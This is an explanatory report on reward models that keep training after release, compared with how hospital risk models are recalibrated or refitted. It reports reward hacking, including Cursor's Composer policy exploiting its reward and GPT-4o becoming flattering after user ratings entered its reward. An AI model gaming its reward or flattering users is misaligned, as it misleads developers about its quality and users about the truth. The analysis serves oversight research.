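# Governing reward models that keep updating themselves after deployment

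## What a reward model is and how it can change after release

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs so that training can favour the higher-scored ones. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants use reward models because the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy for people to recognize when comparing two answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

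In the textbook version, the reward model is no longer used once training ends. Some companies now keep training their systems after release on what users do and say, and revise the reward along the way, so the standard of good behaviour changes while people rely on the system. Medicine has had a related problem for longer. Hospitals use statistical models to predict deaths and complications, the predictions become less accurate as patients and treatments change, and regulators have had to decide which corrections a manufacturer may make without seeking approval again. The feedback loop is tighter with a reward model, because its scores are used to train the system whose outputs it evaluates.

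### From pairs of answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. A reward model learns from many records like this one, which show the answer a person chose but don't include scores.

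The reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and replace it with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person chose A, the penalty is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. *From Approximation to Emergence*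 (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and two versions of a reward model can give the same answer quite different scores while making all the same predictions.

The formula also assumes that everyone who compares answers judges quality on the same scale. In fact, people's scales differ, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences biases the scores. A reward model that keeps learning may therefore change from one version to the next because different people supplied the feedback, even though nobody's taste has changed.

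### From a score to a policy

The policy is the AI model that produces the outputs and trains on the reward model's scores. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. In theory the best policy under that bargain gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × e^(r/τ)

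where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives our two answers, with scores 2 and 1, equal chances. With τ = 1 the trained policy produces A 73% of the time. With τ = 0.25, a weaker penalty, it produces A 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, in many small steps, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization that limits how far each step can go.

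Adding a constant to every score leaves the trained policy as it was. Doubling every score does not, since it has the same effect as halving τ. A revised reward model can therefore rank all answers as before and still push the policy harder, simply because its scores lie further apart. (Some training algorithms rescale the scores within each group of answers, which removes much of this effect.)

### Calibration and drift

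Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reward model is well calibrated, people prefer response A in about 80% of the pairs where the model predicts an 80% chance that they will. A model can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking both accuracy and calibration on comparisons held out of training.

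Statisticians summarize calibration with two numbers. They convert each predicted probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a line that predicts the observed outcomes from them:

log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has intercept 0 and slope 1. The intercept, which analysts usually estimate with the slope held at 1, shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If a hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death and 100 die, the intercept is −0.81, and adding it to every patient's log-odds lowers the prediction to 10%. The slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. A model whose 90% predictions come true 75% of the time and whose 10% predictions do so 25% of the time has a slope of 0.5.

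The slope and intercept also apply to reward models. In a Bradley-Terry model, the predicted log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so a slope below 1 means that the scores are too far apart. The intercept means little if the order within each pair is arbitrary, because overrating the first answer in some pairs offsets underrating it in others. It becomes informative if, for example, the newer policy's answer always comes first. If the reward model then predicts that people will prefer that answer in 75% of pairs, but they prefer it in 60%, the intercept is −0.69, so the reward model overrates the newer policy.

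Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes a model's outputs less accurate. The inputs change when a reward model trained on questions about cooking starts getting questions about tax. Their relation to outcomes changes when users who once liked long answers come to want short ones, even though the questions and answers stay the same. In *G-CAST*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of drift on a policy by leaving it unchanged while their purchasing assistant, on Alibaba's wholesale platform 1688, grew from 4 tools to 23 and its users' requests grew with it. The policy's average score fell from 0.91 on the first period's requests to 0.64 on those of all four periods together, and was 0.19 on the newest requests alone.

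### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores in ways the designers did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization can turn even small imperfections in the reward model into systematic exploitation, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the arithmetic visible. A policy can give three answers, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, say a confident tone. Let the third answer have that feature in full and the other two lack it. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. On the two common answers the reward model looks fine, since it ranks them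 correctly. Applying the formula for the trained policy gives:

| Strength of penalty | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| τ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| τ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| τ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table. True quality rises until τ = 0.1, so a developer who stopped there would have a better product. More training beyond that point makes the policy worse, but the reward column doesn't show the decline.

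### Three things that can change

When a company "updates the model," any of three things may have changed. The policy can change while the reward model stays fixed, as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model can change, which affects users only once someone trains a policy on the new scores or uses them to select answers. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, the weights can also change.

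The last of these is easy to overlook because every component stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on a general reward model and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54 if the general model gets 90% of the weight, but loses by 0.60 to 0.70 if the two scores are weighted equally. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for its GPT-4o model and, in the company's words as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

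Some of the signals in such a total are not learned. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models from rule-based checkers, such as a program that runs tests on generated code. A checker has no learned parameters that can drift, but it goes out of date when the task changes, and editing its rules changes the standard just as retraining a reward model does.

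### Four degrees of automation

How a reward changes matters as much for oversight as what changes. Four degrees cover the AI cases discussed here.

| Degree | What starts a revision | Where the new judgements come from |
|---|---|---|
| One | A decision by staff | Staff, who edit the reward themselves |
| Two | A schedule | New feedback from users, annotators or a stronger model |
| Three | A monitor that finds a fault | New feedback, or an audit of the suspect scores |
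| Four | The training loop itself | The reward model's own scores |

The scale is slightly inconsistent because the first three degrees differ mainly in what triggers a revision, while the fourth differs in where the labels come from. A reward model that labels its own data is classed as degree four here, whatever triggers the revision, because nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes.

The GPT-4o update was degree one because people at OpenAI decided to add a signal. Composer, Cursor's coding model, was also degree one, although it looks far more automatic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a policy that trains on users' responses and can reach users in a new version every five hours. When the policy found ways to hack the reward, staff noticed and rewrote the reward. Composer is therefore not an example of a reward model that updates itself,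 because its policy changes quickly but people edit its reward by hand.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives an example of each of the two middle degrees. Ye and Benton trained small models to write stories and research plans, using a weak reward model for routine scoring and an expert to correct it. In the degree-two version, they fine-tuned the reward model on fresh expert grades at a fixed interval of every few hundred training steps. In the degree-three version, they checked 100 expert grades every 50 steps, and the reward model's instructions were rewritten whenever the expert's scores had fallen by one standard deviation or more. The "expert" was a stronger AI model standing in for a person, so the experiment tests the mechanics of correction but not how well human experts would perform in that role.

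G-CAST, the system Yu and colleagues built for the purchasing assistant, is also degree three. A reliability check pauses training and opens a revision of the reward. The reward consists largely of rules, and people still audit it. SAVE, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, is degree four. It is a reward model that grades the policy's answers and then trains on those grades. Of these systems, only G-CAST revises its reward partly automatically in a live product. Ye and Benton's experiment and SAVE ran in research training, and no users depended on the result.

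### The case for updating

A frozen reward model is trained on answers from an earlier version of the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that parameters estimated from those answers are statistically inconsistent for a later policy, meaning that more data of the same kind would not remove the error. The paper's method gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers, and refits the reward model after every few policy updates. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Because the method collects no new preference judgments, the gain is fairly clean evidence that using an outdated reward model had hurt results.

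Ye and Benton found that training against an uncorrected weak reward model raised the expert's scores at first but lowered them within a few hundred steps. Stopped at its best point, this training achieved 8% of the improvement from direct training on expert scores for the story-writing model, and 39% for the research-planning model. Scheduled fine-tuning of the reward model raised both figures to 100%, using a third of the expert grades for story writing and a tenth for research planning. Part of that gain must come from the reward model's initial training on expert grades, which the weak reward model never had. Rewriting the reward model's instructions achieved only about 35% in both settings, which for research plans was no better than leaving the reward model alone.

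Users and products change too. When a product gains new tools, the reward function can penalize correct behaviour that its rules don't cover. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites work on shifting preferences in which a simple rule that gives old comparisons less weight kept losses within bounds. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, got worse under the same conditions.

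In *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the broadest argument for learning after release. They borrow a definition under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best possible agents never stop learning. A checkers program can stop once it has solved the game, but they argue that most deployed systems can't, because the world is more complex than any model of it and keeps changing for four reasons. The system's own actions alter it, as when a recommender shapes its users' tastes. Outside conditions shift with seasons or markets. Goals change when regulations or priorities do. Situations also arise that were not in the training data. They conclude that if a system still receives a reward signal after release, a setting they call "measurable deployment", freezing it makes it perform worse than it could.

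Lyft and Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, are two commercial cases of continual learning. In 2021, Lyft let its method for matching drivers to riders keep learning from live results, and reported more than $30 million a year in added revenue. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and collects data for a new version in an hour and a half to two hours. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions than an older one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This does not show how continual learning compares with careful periodic retraining on the same data, and withholding doubtful suggestions will by itself raise the acceptance rate.

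Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed, well-tested policy is safer by arguing that such a policy degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is a sound argument against leaving a system unchanged for years, but a developer can also release tested updates at intervals. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of learning but object that people decide when it happens. Auditors may prefer it for that reason. Behdin and colleagues also recommend treating checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This is hard to reconcile with their own call for a fallback policy, and it would leave an auditor with no fixed version to test.

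More importantly for reward models, the argument is about policies, and the paper limits it to cases where a reward signal exists and can be trusted. Only one of the four reasons, changing goals, concerns the reward itself, and according to the paper those changes will probably come mostly from designers and other stakeholders. Nothing in the paper supports letting the reward signal revise itself.

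A frozen reward does not always go stale quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward once, on answers by four other models, then froze it and trained a small model against it for 100 steps. The questions had an answer key, so the researchers could check all 25,600 answers in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout, with no sign of reward hacking. One hundred steps is a short run, and questions with known answers are the easy case, but the result suggests measuring staleness before trying to fix it.

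### When the measure moves with what it measures

The basic worry about updating is that the current policy shapes what the next reward model learns. In repeated rounds of RLHF, the policy generates the answers on which that reward model trains (*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, 2026). A policy that has learned to sound confident will supply few hesitant answers for people to compare, so the next reward model will learn little about when hesitation is right. Penalizing the policy for straying from a reference policy slows this down, but *Controllable AI* notes that the penalty does not repair a reward that is stale or open to exploitation.

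If the policy's average score rises from 1.0 to 1.5 after an update to both models, the answers may be better, the reward model may have become more lenient, or the zero point of its scale may have moved. The Bradley-Terry formula allows this last change because it depends only on the differences between scores. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every version of the policy with one frozen reward, whatever reward it had trained on. Another remedy is an anchor set, a group of human-judged comparisons kept out of all training and used only to check the reward model. Both the frozen reward and the anchor set go out of date, though. An anchor set from two years ago records what people wanted then, so somebody has to add fresh comparisons while keeping the old ones for continuity.

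The worry is greatest at degree four. A reward model that slightly overrates flattery will label flattering answers as good, train on those labels, and overrate flattery with more confidence. *EvoHIL* (2026), a method for training robots, shows that a reward model can update automatically without this feedback loop. Its reward comes from an image classifier that detects whether the robot has succeeded and updates itself while the robot works. Human events define the labels, a prediction by the classifier can never become a positive training example on its own, and each candidate version must pass a check on held-out data before it is used to compute rewards.

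## A lung transplant survival model: recalibrating compared with refitting

Hospital risk models are easier to study than reward models because their labels come from outside the model. Updating the model doesn't change whether a patient is recorded as alive a year after surgery. Researchers can therefore replay years of records, apply different kinds of update, and measure which keeps the predictions accurate.

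### Why clinical risk models drift

A clinical risk model is a formula, usually a regression, that turns facts about a patient into the probability of an outcome. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) attribute drift to changes in the patients, in how common a disease is, and in health policy. EuroSCORE, a 1999 model of death after heart surgery, soon went out of date because surgical results improved so fast, but its successor didn't appear until 2012. Jenkins and colleagues also cite work in which new ways of measuring a predictor disrupted calibration in nine real cases.

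Some models are already out of date when they are released. If an outcome grows steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years matches the outcome's frequency at the midpoint, two and a half years before collection ends.

Updating a model can also disrupt care. The team behind QRISK, a British model of heart attack and stroke risk, revises it every year. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* that a patient's calculated risk then jumps even though nothing about the patient has changed. Doctors consider statins for people whose risk is above 10%, so a jump from 9% to 11% can change someone's treatment.

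### Replaying six years of transplants

The Lung Allocation Score helped decide who received donor lungs in the United States, and it relied partly on a prediction of survival in the year after transplant. The score was adopted in 2005 and had only two updates by 2015. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, examined how more frequent updates would have affected the survival predictions.

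The baseline model is a logistic regression fitted to data from 2,853 adults who received lung transplants between 2007 and 2009. Of these, 508 (17.8%) died within a year. The model has 15 estimated parameters and eight predictors, including age, a blood measure of kidney function and the distance a patient could walk in six minutes.

Schnellinger and colleagues then went through the 10,948 transplants of 2010 to 2015 one quarter at a time. They tested each version of the model's predictions on the next quarter's patients before using those patients' data in an update. Each update built on the one before.

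One-year mortality in this period was 13.2%, so the baseline model tended to predict too many deaths. The gap between 17.8% and 13.2% is about 0.35 in log-odds, which is roughly how far the intercept had to fall.

The study compared five strategies:

- never updating;
- recalibrating the intercept, which shifts all predictions up or down together;
- recalibrating the intercept and the slope, which also stretches or compresses their spread;
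- refitting, which keeps the list of predictors but estimates all 15 parameters afresh;
- the closed testing procedure, which uses statistical tests to choose among the other four at each date.

### Two measures of error

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. A predicted 20% risk of death adds 0.04 to the total if the patient lives and 0.64 if the patient dies. Giving every patient in the later period the same 13.2% risk would have produced a score of 0.115, so small differences in score matter.

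The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic measures calibration alone. Analysts sort patients by predicted risk into groups, usually ten, and add up for all the groups

(observed deaths − expected deaths)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of patients in the group and p their average predicted risk. A group of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 18% should have 180 deaths. If 130 die, the group adds 17 to the total. For a well-calibrated model tested on new patients in ten groups, the total averages about 10. It grows with the number of patients, so comparisons are fair only within one dataset.

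The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter on the latest quarter's data. AUC is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | Hosmer-Lemeshow | Calibration slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 290.5 | 0.791 | 0.603 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 29.3 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
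| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 18.5 | 0.771 | 0.601 |
| Closed testing procedure | 12 | 0.116 | 118.4 | 0.118 | 0.575 |
| Refit | 24 | 0.118 | 357.8 | 0.021 | 0.570 |

Recalibrating the model by changing one number each quarter removed most of the calibration error. Refitting changed all 15 numbers, but it left the Brier score the same as with no updates and made calibration worse.

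None of these models was good at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The unchanged model had a slightly worse Brier score than predicting 13.2% for every patient, and the recalibrated versions did only slightly better than that uniform prediction. Recalibration corrected the overall level of risk, which was the main thing that had drifted, but it could not make a weak set of predictors more informative.

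### Why refitting failed

The calibration line for the refitted models has a slope of 0.021 and an intercept of −1.835. According to that line, patients with a predicted risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 13%, and patients with a predicted risk of 90% had an actual risk of about 14%, so the predictions were almost meaningless as probabilities. With an AUC of 0.570, the models still ranked patients somewhat better than chance, so a minority of extreme predictions probably caused much of the miscalibration.

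An average quarter had 456 transplants and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the model's 15 parameters. A common but crude rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten. The effects of rare characteristics are even harder to estimate. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a rise in creatinine (the kidney measure) of 150% or more, so those quarters provided no information about the effect of such a rise. If only a few patients have a characteristic and all of them survive, the best-fitting coefficient tends towards minus infinity, and the model predicts a risk near zero for the next patient who has it.

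The intercept is estimated from all 60 deaths, so its standard error is about 0.14 in log-odds, well below the drift of 0.35 that it had to correct.

### Longer intervals and older data

Schnellinger and colleagues gave the refits more data in two ways. They either waited longer between updates, so that more new patients accumulated, or kept updating every quarter but used a sliding window. The window combines the newest quarter with earlier ones and drops the oldest as it moves forward. Both approaches improved the refitted models' calibration slope.

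| Data in each refit | Deaths per parameter | Slope when refitting waits for that much new data | Slope when refitting every quarter on a sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 quarters | 8 | 0.180 | 0.362 |
| 4 quarters | 16 | 0.499 | 0.532 |
| 8 quarters | 32 | 0.570 | 0.761 |

The two slopes in each row come from the same amount of data, so the difference between them is mostly due to waiting to update the model. A model refitted every two years becomes out of date between refits, and patients in the first two years of the replay still got predictions from the baseline model.

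Recalibration needed less data than refitting, but it worked less well when done less often. Recalibrating the intercept every two years instead of every quarter raised the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic from 29.3 to 69.8, worsening calibration. Longer sliding windows made little difference when the researchers recalibrated only the intercept, but they helped when the researchers recalibrated the slope too. With a year of data in the window, the calibration slope reached 0.914.

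Two of the paper's general statements need qualifying. Schnellinger and colleagues write in the abstract that more frequent updating gave better results whatever the strategy, but their tables show that refitting on new data alone did worse when it was done more often. They also conclude that refitting never did better than recalibration. That is right for the Brier score, but with eight quarters in the window, refitting had a Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic of 25.3, better than the 31.6 for recalibrating the intercept, though not quite as good as the 22.2 for recalibrating intercept and slope.

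### Letting a statistical test choose the update

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed the closed testing procedure in 2017 to stop analysts from changing more of a model than the data justify. It first tests whether the refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the old one. If it doesn't, the analyst keeps the old model. Otherwise, the procedure compares the refitted model with the old model after recalibrating its intercept, then after recalibrating both its intercept and slope, and selects the simplest version that the refitted model does not significantly improve on.

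In the quarterly replay, the procedure left the model unchanged 12 times, recalibrated the intercept three times and the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times. Making half as many updates is an advantage where a regulator must approve each version or hospitals must install it. But the five refits seem to have caused most of the harm. When Schnellinger and colleagues gave the procedure two quarters of data in each window, it made eight updates, none of them a refit, and the slope was 0.766. With four quarters it again made eight updates, but five were refits, and the slope fell to 0.572 despite the extra data.

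A significant test result means that the old model no longer fits, but 60 deaths may still be too few to estimate a replacement. Schnellinger and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a small batch gives the test too little power and an outdated model stays in use. Recalibration also needs only predictions and outcomes, which hospitals can pool without sharing every patient's full record.

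### A trigger for COVID-19 survival models

The transplant replay used the one-year outcomes of each quarter's patients to correct predictions for the next quarter's, which is unrealistic because nobody can know within three months who will survive a year. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, found that this design makes updating look better than it is. In their own replay, an update took effect only after the 28-day follow-up period had passed.

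Their models predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 to Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, would survive for 28 days. The researchers fitted the models to data from 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, then replayed the next two years with data from 25,677 more. Survival rose from 77% in the early patients to 89% in the later ones as treatments, vaccines and virus variants changed.

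Levy and colleagues measured miscalibration with the integrated calibration index, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency along a smoothed curve. For their main model, the index was 0.047 at a hospital left out of the fitting and 0.119 on the later patients if nobody updated the model. The AUC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, so a hospital that monitored ranking alone would have seen little wrong even though the predicted probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average.

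The trigger uses a sliding window of 2,000 patients that moves forward 500 at a time. After each move, a program calculates the index for the current model. If the index is above 0.03, the program updates the model on those 2,000 patients. The threshold is well above random variation, which moves the death rate among 2,000 such patients by only about 0.7 percentage points either way.

Every kind of update worked, lowering the main model's index to 0.021 with a recalibrated intercept, 0.016 with a recalibrated intercept and slope, and 0.014 with a refit on the same predictors. Levy and colleagues preferred recalibrating the intercept and slope because it needs fewer patients and adjusts fewer parameters than refitting. Reselecting the predictors during the refit gave no consistent benefit, and for a model built from decision trees it lowered the AUC from 0.762 to 0.736.

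They also estimated whether a doctor would make better decisions by using the models than by treating all patients alike. Without updates, the models would have made decisions worse over a wide range of risk thresholds, but the updated models were generally useful.

These results probably overstate performance slightly. The researchers chose the window size and the threshold by rerunning the replay up to November 2021, which covers most of the period for which they report results. Hospital staff also used an earlier version of the main model for triage, so its predictions may have influenced some of the outcomes.

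### Detecting drift statistically

With a fixed threshold, someone has to decide in advance how much miscalibration is too much and how many patients to look at. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, developed a method that uses the data to choose the number of patients. The first of its three parts is a calibration curve that shifts slightly each time a patient's outcome arrives, which gives a current estimate of how far off the predictions are.

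The second part monitors those errors over a window of varying length. The drift detector splits the recent record into an older and a newer stretch, at many possible points, and checks whether the average error differs by more than chance would explain. While nothing changes, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive. When the newer errors are clearly larger, the detector raises an alarm and discards the older stretch. The remaining stretch indicates which patients to use for the update. In simulations by Davis and colleagues, these suggested sets consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began, as an update requires.

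The third part is another test for choosing between recalibration and refitting. It recommends the simpler method unless the more complex one would perform better. Davis and colleagues later applied this approach to a model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterization. Over six years, it recommended one retraining and two recalibrations. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes the study and reports that this approach gave better calibration than keeping the original model, which overestimated the risk, or retraining every year.

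Every method described so far needs outcomes, which can take months to arrive. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, looked for changes in the inputs alone. The monitoring system detected shifts in demographics, in where patients were admitted from and in laboratory tests, and updates triggered by these shifts improved predictions during the pandemic. Input monitoring gives an earlier warning, but it cannot detect when a treatment makes patients with the same inputs less likely to die.

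### Monitoring in hospitals since 2025

Routine practice lags behind these methods. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review of models that hospitals had put into use, suggests that many lacked an updating strategy. Recent proposals are fairly modest. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, a 2026 paper on intensive care, recommends that each hospital check the intercept, the slope and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths every quarter, and recalibrate when one of them leaves a preset range. Hospital staff could do this without access to the model's internals.

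Overall checks of this kind can miss harm to a minority. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) added laboratory results to a model that predicts which patients will need admission. At the second of two hospitals, 67% of stays had these results. The AUC rose, and the order among patients without results hardly changed. But those patients moved down the overall ranking as a group, so the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk included only 4.9% of the admitted patients without results, compared with 22.6% after ordinary retraining. A hospital could easily overlook a loss like this, because *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical models from 2014 to 2023, describes current practice as monitoring and updating models for the whole patient population.

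Someone must also act on a warning. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, describes a lack of clear responsibility for this work. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on medical device safety, urged hospitals to decide who may take an AI device offline before they buy it. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate such devices in everyday use. Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to take part.

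The most ambitious project is PRECISE-AI, a four-year programme run by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk health research. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* states that no clinical AI model gets regular accuracy tests while in use, and that hospitals rely mainly on doctors to notice when one deteriorates. The programme is meant to produce tools that establish each patient's true diagnosis or outcome, monitor a model against it, find the cause of any decline and correct it. Separate teams will verify the results. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* asks developers to start with two clinical uses and validate each at three sites.

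Finding the cause matters because a new scanner and a sicker group of patients may produce the same fall in accuracy but require different corrections. More controversially, ARPA-H wants corrections to work "without the need for human oversight", although the tools would also notify clinicians, developers, hospital administrators and regulators of a decline. The transplant study gives a reason for caution, because its closed testing procedure also selected corrections automatically and, with data on only 60 deaths, selected a damaging one five times.

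### How much to change at once

The number of deaths per parameter explains much of why refitting failed for lung transplants but worked for COVID-19. A window of 2,000 COVID-19 patients contained about 220 deaths, or about 31 for each of the seven parameters in a logistic regression with six predictors. The transplant refits reached that ratio, and matched the Brier score of recalibration, only when the window contained two years of data. Two datasets cannot establish a universal minimum, and the ratio does not reflect how unevenly the evidence is spread among predictors.

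Some methods fall between recalibrating and refitting. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues describe one that refits the model and then pulls each coefficient back towards its recalibrated value. Another, Bayesian updating, starts from the old estimates and moves them only as far as the new data warrant. A "forgetting factor", 0.99 in one study, makes the old estimates slightly less certain at each step so that the model can keep adapting. A quarter with no large rises in creatinine would then leave the coefficient for such rises roughly unchanged rather than impossible to estimate. Bayesian updating did not outperform recalibration of the same model in the COVID-19 replay (their calibration indexes were 0.024 and 0.015), but that replay had enough data for simpler methods.

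*Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of blood tests for cancer, recommends deciding how far to update a model from the kind and size of the decline and the amount of new data. The transplant results suggest making the amount of new data a hard limit. A developer could set in advance how many new outcomes are needed before an automatic update may change the intercept, the slope or the individual coefficients. A large fall in accuracy would then justify an urgent review but not, by itself, a large update. The size of a reward model's update should also depend on the amount of new evidence supporting it, whether or not recalibration has a counterpart for reward models.

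## Intensive care models retrained on outcomes they had changed

The transplant replay used outcomes that the model could not affect, but a model does affect outcomes once doctors act on its predictions. A warning leads to closer monitoring or earlier treatment, and some patients who would have died survive. The hospital's records then show dangerous test results followed by survival. This change to the training data, caused by using the model, is called feedback contamination. Unlike ordinary drift, it gets worse as the model becomes more useful.

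### How treatment hides a danger sign

Suppose that 1,000 intensive care patients a year have the same test results, and 400 of them would die under usual care. Extra treatment halves the number of deaths. The hospital gives it to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 30%, and retrains the prediction model each year on the latest year's patients.

| Year | Predicted risk | Extra treatment | Deaths |
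|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |

The first model predicts the risk correctly, and treatment based on its predictions saves 200 people. Because they survived, the retrained model estimates a risk of only 20% for the same test results, so doctors stop the treatment and the deaths return. Recalibration would do the same harm. At the end of year 1, a calibration check would give an intercept of −0.98, which normally means that a model predicts too many deaths. Here the predictions were correct for patients under usual care, but the records describe patients who received more than usual care.

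Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described the problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* before anyone had simulated it in detail. They argued that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) calls the danger "updating away useful signals".

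### Simulating 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the size of the effect with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated the models' influence by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for a share of the patients whom a model had correctly flagged as likely to die. They called this share the effective intervention rate. A rate of 5% means that one correct warning in 20 saves a life.

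After each retraining, the researchers reset the alarm threshold so that the model still flagged 90% of deaths. Any damage then shows up mainly in specificity, the share of survivors the model leaves unflagged. The published losses are relative, so the table adds examples in absolute terms from an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022).

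| Scenario | Measure | Relative loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | Specificity | 9–39% | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity | 8–15% | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Using the two models at the same time | Effective accuracy | 1–28% | 0.49 to 0.35 |

In the first example, which used a rate of 5%, the smallest effect simulated, false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Raising the rate to 50% did surprisingly little further damage. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no influence, 0.48 at 5% and 0.41 at 50%.

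One explanation may be a second assumption, which the researchers call neglect. They assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe would die because staff relied on that judgment. In a group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom would die without the model, warnings that prevent 5% of the deaths it flags remove 45 deaths from the records. At the example's specificity of 0.44, neglect adds about 40. These added deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so the threshold has to fall a long way for the model to keep flagging 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but the size of the loss may depend a good deal on this assumption.

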